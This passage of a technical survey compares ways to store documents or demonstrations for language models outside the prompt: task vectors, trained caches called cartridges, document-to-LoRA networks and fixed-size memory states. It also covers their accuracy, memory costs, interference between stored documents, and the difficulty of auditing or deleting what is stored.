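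So full fine-tuning did better mainly because it used examples that did not fit in the prompt, which is weak evidence that weights store the same examples better than a prompt does. Its clearer advantage is speed, because a fine-tuned model reads only the question. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be preferable to prompting with 1,000 when fast answers matter, but they add that serving a separate model for each task can cost more than serving one general model with different prompts. Each fully fine-tuned copy of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

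### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can use demonstrations that are no longer in the prompt, without any training. Each layer of a model computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model predicts its answer at the last arrow, so the numbers there should reflect what it has inferred about the task. The method copies them:

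1. Give the model the demonstrations and a dummy question, such as "Plum →".
2. Record the numbers at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. This list is the task vector.
3. Give the model the real question, "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. At the same layer, replace the numbers at the arrow with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

Inserting the vector kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as naming a country's capital. The vector can also override a prompt. When the demonstrations paired each letter with the next one in the alphabet but the inserted vector came from a capitalization task, one model capitalized the letter 77% of the time.

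A task vector is the same size whether it comes from three demonstrations or three hundred. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that vectors for the same task vary less as the number of demonstrations grows, and that averaging several vectors works better than using one. Averaging could therefore let a model use more examples than fit in its context window.

The method loses more on ordinary classification. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested it with 30 demonstrations per task and developed a version of their own. They run 256 unlabeled questions through the model with and without the demonstrations, and record the last layer's numbers h each time. Then they fit a table W so that

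h(with demonstrations) − h(without) ≈ W h(without).

For a new question, the model computes h without demonstrations and adds W h. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over eight datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Preparation | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 63.5% | none | 0.022 s |
| Task vector, 2023 method | 70.8% | 28 s | 0.024 s |
| Fitted table W | 75.5% | 43 s | 0.023 s |
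| 30 demonstrations in the prompt | 82.7% | none | 0.224 s |

The fitted table keeps about five eighths of what the demonstrations add. It saves more time than its preparation takes after about 210 questions, or later if the application caches the demonstrations. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a milder compression that shortens many-shot prompts eightfold at every layer. On tasks with many categories, accuracy typically fell by less than 10%.

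Vectors are most attractive when the demonstrations don't fit in the context window. The image model Qwen-VL has a window of 8,192 tokens and uses 256 for each picture, so 100 illustrated examples would need more than 25,600. Ma, Gou and colleagues (*Where and What Matters*, 2025) gave it such examples four at a time and found the 64 attention heads (small units within the layers) whose activity changed most. They then used reinforcement learning to choose which recorded values to insert there. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, accuracy was 35.2% with no examples, 42.0% with four in the prompt and 58.3% with the inserted values. Finding the locations took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for an earlier method. There is no score for a 100-example prompt because it would not have fit in the window.

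### What a single vector cannot hold

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the others. In the simplified model they analyze, a single demonstration can teach only a rule that sends every input to a multiple of one fixed direction. Suppose such a rule W has to turn x into y and also y into x. Both then lie along the same direction, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. The rule can therefore swap x and y only if they are equal or exact opposites.

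They tested the prediction on Llama 7B with a task that switches a letter's case. Task vectors scored 91% on converting lowercase to uppercase and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when the two were mixed. Ten demonstrations in the prompt gave 100% every time. Vectors did well at copying letters (98%) and fairly well at swapping words with their opposites (73%), which are the two exceptions the argument allows. Using several vectors alongside a few demonstrations helped somewhat.

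When the vectors are trained, they match demonstrations in the prompt on simpler tasks. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) train two vectors per task and add them to the model's input. On the 18 tasks from 2023, their method, STAVE, averaged 91.5% over five older models, while 15 demonstrations in the prompt averaged 90.8%. The comparison favors STAVE because it trained on up to 256 labeled examples per task.

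STAVE also suggests that such vectors mostly get the model to give answers it already had. In a test on questions about images, the right first word often ranked highest among the task's possible answers before any training, yet the model almost never wrote it. The vectors' effect is therefore more like task recognition than task learning, in the terms used earlier for demonstrations.

### Cartridges

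A document contains far more detail than a rule for changing letters, and needs a larger store. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, replace a document's key-value cache with a much smaller one that they train:

1. Cut the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. Show the model one chunk at a time and have it ask itself questions about the text and answer them.
3. Start a small cache from the document's opening tokens.
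4. Adjust the numbers in the cache until the model, using only the cache, predicts nearly the same words as it does when it reads the chunk. The weights don't change.

The self-questioning is essential. A cache trained only to predict the document's text let the model recite that text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of question poorly.

With the full recipe, cartridges matched ordinary prompting while using 38.6 times less memory on average. The saving was about tenfold for medical records and up to a hundredfold for research papers. Training uses only one chunk of the document at a time, so the document can also be longer than the window. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model with a 128,000-token window learned from a 484,000-token version of the Kalamang grammar book. Its translations into English scored 11 points higher than with the first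 130,000 tokens in the prompt. They were about as good as with a 60,000-token version that fit in the window because people had removed the irrelevant parts.

Training one cartridge took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs, far more compute than reading the document once, so it makes sense only for a document that will be queried many times.

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained a separate cartridge for each document in five collections. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores on four of those collections when the model had the right document or cartridge.

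| What the model had | Patient records | Stories and articles | Financial reports | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Full text | 87.4 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Cartridge, half the length | 81.1 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| Cartridge, 1/20 of the length | 78.9 | 77.6 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| Cartridge, 1/100 of the length | 77.3 | 76.4 | 23.0 | 74.7 |

On patient records, most of the loss is already present at half the length and grows slowly as the cartridge shrinks further, so lack of room is probably not the main cause. On financial reports, where the questions require calculations from tables, accuracy keeps falling as the cartridge shrinks. Figures in a table are hard to predict from one another, and the limit on what a summary can hold also applies to a trained cache.

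A cartridge saves room in the context window and in the processor's memory, but not on disk. A patient record of 11,700 tokens is a text file of less than 50 kilobytes. A cartridge of that record takes up about 80 megabytes, even at a twentieth of the record's length in tokens.

### Turning a document into a weight update

Instead of training a new store for every document, a developer can train a second network once to write the store in a single pass. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes such a system:

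1. The original model reads the document, and the system records its internal numbers at every layer.
2. The second network condenses them into a fixed number of vectors.
3. It converts those vectors into the tables A and B of a LoRA correction.
4. The model answers questions with the correction loaded and no document in the prompt.

The second network trained for 80,000 steps on whole texts and another 20,000 on texts split into up to eight pieces, so that corrections from separate pieces would work together. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a similar design and takes its training signal from the same model reading the document and the question together. *Internalizer* (2026) is meant for very large models. Most of its network is independent of the model it is used with, so developers can move it to another model by replacing thin input and output layers.

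These corrections are compact because r is small, but they take up more space in total as documents accumulate. *Internalizer* joins the corrections for separate chunks side by side, so their combined size grows with the length of the text. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, point out that keeping one correction per document can become unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They merge documents into a single correction of fixed size, and get better results by combining the condensed vectors before converting them than by combining finished corrections. The fixed size keeps storage from growing, but it also limits how much detail the correction can retain.

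Eyuboglu and colleagues trained corrections and caches of about the same size on the Kalamang book, and the caches scored 4.5 points higher. Because they trained the corrections step by step, the result doesn't measure what is lost when a network produces a correction in a single pass.

### Learning while reading, and states of fixed size

A model can also update its own weights as it goes through a text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a toy model that has no attention and sees only the latest token. To give it a memory, the software takes a small training step after each token:

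W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

Here ℓ_t measures how badly the model predicted token t, ∇ℓ_t is the direction of weight change that would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. By the end, the weights hold some information from the text but take up no more memory than before. The model needs no separate preparation for each document, but reading takes more computation because every step requires a gradient as well as a prediction.

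Other models keep a fixed-size state without training as they read. In the simplest form of linear attention, a layer replaces its growing cache with one table S. For each token it adds the product of the token's value v and key k:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

A later token looks up a value by multiplying S by a query q. The result is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches q. Suppose each of the tool library's 200 loans has a key of length 1 and its fee as the value. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, a query equal to the key of loan 137 returns that loan's fee, because every other term is zero. But if each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so some of the 200 keys must overlap, and a query for one of those loans also picks up part of the fees of the loans it overlaps with.

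If each value also has 128 numbers, the table is as large as the ordinary cache for 64 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it is 2,000 times smaller than the ordinary cache. However, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models with a constant-size memory, including those that train while reading, did not match ordinary attention on tasks that require exact recall. Developers usually have to train such models from scratch or convert existing ones through a complex process, whereas they can add a cartridge to an existing model as it is. Hybrid models, which combine constant-size memory layers with ordinary attention layers, were already gaining popularity. The ordinary layers can look up exact details, but their cache still grows with the text.

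### Forgetting and interference

Storing a document in the weights can damage unrelated abilities. As Eyuboglu and colleagues enlarged the LoRA correction for the Kalamang book from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With a trained cache of up to 0.96 gigabytes, it fell only to 54.3%. Both methods leave the original weights intact, so unloading the correction or cache restores the original model. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so the developer needs a saved copy to restore them.

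Stored documents can also interfere with one another. Hardalov and colleagues trained a separate cartridge for each of 20 patients. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the relevant patient's cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was worse than with no records at all. Eyuboglu and colleagues had combined pairs of separately trained cartridges with good results, so interference may grow with the number of cartridges loaded.

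Training the cartridges together solved most of the problem. Hardalov and colleagues loaded other patients' cartridges alongside the right one in a quarter of the training examples, and accuracy with all 20 cartridges loaded rose to 77.8%. The same model scored 65.5% when it read the records as text in groups of ten. Here a compressed store did better than a long prompt, while taking up about 11,700 tokens instead of 236,000. However, a system that receives new documents every day might have to repeat some of the joint training.

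Putting everything into one store worked badly. A single 20,000-token cartridge for 380 financial reports scored 14.1%, compared with 45.0% for separate cartridges at about the same compression.

### Inspecting and deleting what is stored

A person could repair the faulty cheat sheet by editing its text, but a cartridge or a weight update is a long list of numbers. Hardalov and colleagues warn that such numbers may retain private information in ways that are hard to audit or redact, and that nobody knows how much of that information an outsider could extract. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) examines the inside of a trained cache, but describes its investigation as preliminary.

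One way to inspect a stored document is to ask the model about it. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) loads a weight correction and queries the model with no document in the prompt. The accuracy of the model's account of the document depends on the network that wrote the correction. If the account omits something, an auditor can't tell from it whether the correction omits it too.

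Deleting a whole document can be easy if it is stored separately. When Hardalov and colleagues left out a patient's cartridge, accuracy on questions about that patient dropped to between 27% and 31%, so the other cartridges apparently held little usable information about that patient. Removing one sentence from a record is harder because it probably requires retraining that record's cartridge. If a correction has been merged into the model's weights, or the whole model has been fine-tuned, there is no separate file to remove.

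Memory research in general has paid less attention to this problem. Ding and colleagues' survey of always-on agents coded 435 works and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or giving it up. The survey describes rollback, which undoes the effects of a bad record, as the rarest capability. Text stores have the problem too, because a deleted message may survive in a summary, but a person can at least search the summary for it.

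### Recall or skill

Most of these methods train a model to imitate one that has the text in its prompt. This training can preserve the benefit of reading the text, and can work better than a long prompt that the model reads badly, as with the 20 patients. It isn't designed to teach the model anything it couldn't have worked out from the text.

Nearly all the cartridge tests are questions about facts in a document. Translating Kalamang is the closest to a skill, but the grammar book helps mostly through its example sentences, so recalling words and phrases may explain much of the cartridge's success. Fine-tuning on labeled examples doesn't train a model to imitate one that has the material in its prompt, so it could in principle go further. In Bertsch and colleagues' experiments, it usually beat in-context learning only with far more data. The weights view predicts that a model can fail with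 the complete material in its prompt and succeed after training on it, but none of these studies found such a case.

Byrnes considers it essential that later learning builds on earlier learning. The document-to-weights systems also lack this feature, because the same unchanged model reads every document. If the documents were successive chapters of a linear algebra textbook, the correction for chapter ten would come from a model that had not learned the previous nine. Training while reading does have this feature, since the weights that process chapter ten have already changed in response to the earlier chapters. This work has not yet tested whether those changes would help a model understand eigenvectors, and not just predict the textbook's next word.
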